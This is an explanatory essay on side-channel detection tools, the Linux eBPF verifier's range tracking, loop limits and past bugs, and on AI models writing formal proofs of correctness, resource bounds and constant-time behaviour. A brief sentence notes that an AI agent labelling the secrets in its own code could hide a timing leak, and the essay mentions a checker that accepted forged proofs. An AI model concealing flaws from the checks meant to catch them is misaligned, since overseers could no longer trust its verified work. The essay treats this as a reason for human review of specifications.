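In a 2023 evaluation, Antoine Geimer and colleagues classified 34 tools for finding side channels and tested five of them on vulnerabilities that people had recently discovered by hand. The tools struggled for three main reasons. Some couldn't handle instructions that process several numbers at once, which fast cryptographic code uses heavily. Some didn't track secrets that affect a value only through a branch. Others expected secrets to arrive as inputs, so they had no way to mark a secret that the program generates itself, such as a new key.

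In 2024, Marcel Fourné and colleagues gave six constant-time tools to 24 students. All six had usability problems serious enough to get in the way. Students may find such tools harder to use than professional cryptographers would, but much of the difficulty is in installing a tool, writing a small program around the code under test and interpreting the output, which AI agents can already do. However, an agent that also labels the secrets in its own code can hide a leak.

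### A checker inside Linux

Linux has an automatic code checker that has been in everyday use for years. Users can load small programs into the kernel in a format called eBPF, for example to filter network traffic. A fault in one could crash the machine or let an attacker take it over, so the kernel's verifier checks each eBPF program before it runs, without requiring a proof from the programmer.

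The verifier follows the paths through a program and tracks the range of values each register could hold. Suppose a program takes a number i between 0 and 255 from a network packet and reads table[i] from a table with 16 entries. The verifier rejects it because i could be 200. If the program first exits whenever i is greater than 15, the verifier narrows the range to 0 to 15 and accepts the read.

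The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier goes through ordinary loops one iteration at a time, and rejects the program if it has examined a million instructions without finishing. It also limits the stack to 512 bytes. Every accepted program therefore has a memory limit and at least a rough time limit.

The drawback is that the verifier rejects some safe programs. Suppose i is between 0 and 15, and a program sets j = 15 − i and reads table[i + j] from a table with 16 entries. The read is safe because the sum is always 15. But the verifier tracks the ranges of i and j separately, so it calculates that the sum could be as high as 30. Programmers have to rewrite such code until the verifier accepts it, and a compiler optimization can undo their changes. BCF, the system whose checker accepted forged proofs, lets programmers supply a proof in these cases.

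Pressure to accept more programs has also weakened the time limit. A newer function called bpf_loop runs a piece of code up to 2^23 times (about 8 million), and the verifier doesn't go through every round. Programs can nest these loops, so a program that is certain to finish can still run for an impractically long time. Two levels allow 2^46 rounds, which take more than 19 hours at a billion rounds a second, and a third level would take thousands of years.

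The verifier has had serious bugs too. In 2020, Manfred Paul found that it calculated wrong ranges for some 32-bit operations. A malicious program could use a large number where the verifier had calculated a small one, which let it write outside the permitted memory and take control of the machine. In 2023, a fuzzer built at Google found that the verifier, which saves time by skipping paths equivalent to ones it has already checked, sometimes skipped paths that were not equivalent.

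Linux now lets only privileged users load eBPF programs by default, partly because of bugs in the verifier and partly because attackers could use eBPF programs to carry out Spectre attacks on the kernel. So even the most widely deployed check of this kind is no longer the only safeguard against untrusted users' code.

### What cheaper proofs change

Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that writing proofs is an ideal job for language models, because a checker rejects an invalid proof and the model can try again. Progress on benchmarks has since been fast. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) set 189 programming tasks in Lean. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model at the time, proved its code correct in 3.6% of the tasks at the first attempt, and in 22.2% after up to 64 rounds of corrections. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) used a different set of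 tasks, 423 specifications from a "vericoding" benchmark, for which a model has to write both the code and the proof. GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of them with up to 50 calls to the model per task.

These tasks are mostly small. The median program in VERINA has nine lines. Neither benchmark scores running time or leakage. One VERINA task is to remove the item at position k from an array. The specification requires the result to be one item shorter, with the items before position k unchanged and the later ones moved one position earlier. A program that first copied the array a million times would still get full marks.

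Adding a time limit to such a task would be simple. The benchmark could count steps with a cost semantics and require, say, at most 10n + 10 steps for an array of n items. Checking for leakage would need a larger change. VERINA tests a specification by checking that it rejects examples of bad behaviour, each a single input with a wrong output. A single run can't show a timing leak, so the examples would have to be pairs of runs with different secrets.

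AI has so far done less for resource bounds and leaks than for functional proofs. Dall'Olio's plugin, which Claude wrote, still uses a conventional solver to search for bounds, and CryptoProver's $467 proof does not cover timing. Using models to repair leaks is only a student project so far, at Graz University of Technology. ISEC's *LLM-based Side-Channel Hardening* proposes to test whether models can remove known side channels from short programs, and then from larger ones.

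The parts for a repair loop already exist. When Binsec/Rel finds a leak in the compiled program, a model can rewrite the code, and Binsec/Rel can then check the new binary in case the compiler has restored a branch that leaks secret data. A functional proof would show that the repair hasn't changed the program's output.

Many of these methods' limits come from a shortage of labour, which AI can supply. Dall'Olio's plugin found no suitable number V to bound the loops in one version of insertion sort. A model could suggest one, and the existing checker would reject it if it were wrong. Someone could also extend the constant-time tools to handle the instructions and function calls they can't follow. Proofs about machine code have to be redone whenever the compiler changes, which is tedious for people but much less of a problem if an AI can do it overnight.

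Limits on time and memory can often be specified too. OSS-Fuzz already reports inputs that make a test program run too long or use too much memory. Anthropic's method could turn those limits into theorems, as it did for crashes. It could prove, for example, that a program executes at most ten billion instructions on any input under 64 MB. These proofs would be harder because they need a bound for every loop as well as a guarantee that each iteration is safe.

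The fuzz tests don't contain a specification for leaks, because they treat the whole input as data and don't mark any of it as secret. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. For leaks, these are the secrecy labels and the list of permitted leaks, which an AI model can draft but a person has to approve.

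Proving a time limit in seconds also requires a model of the hardware. *Formally-Verified, Tight Timing Constraints for Machine Code* (Averill, 2025) presents a Rocq framework for proving how long machine code takes to run. The framework relies on a formal description of each instruction's timing. More AI labour can't supply that description for processors whose designs are secret, and even millions of measurements could miss the slowest case.
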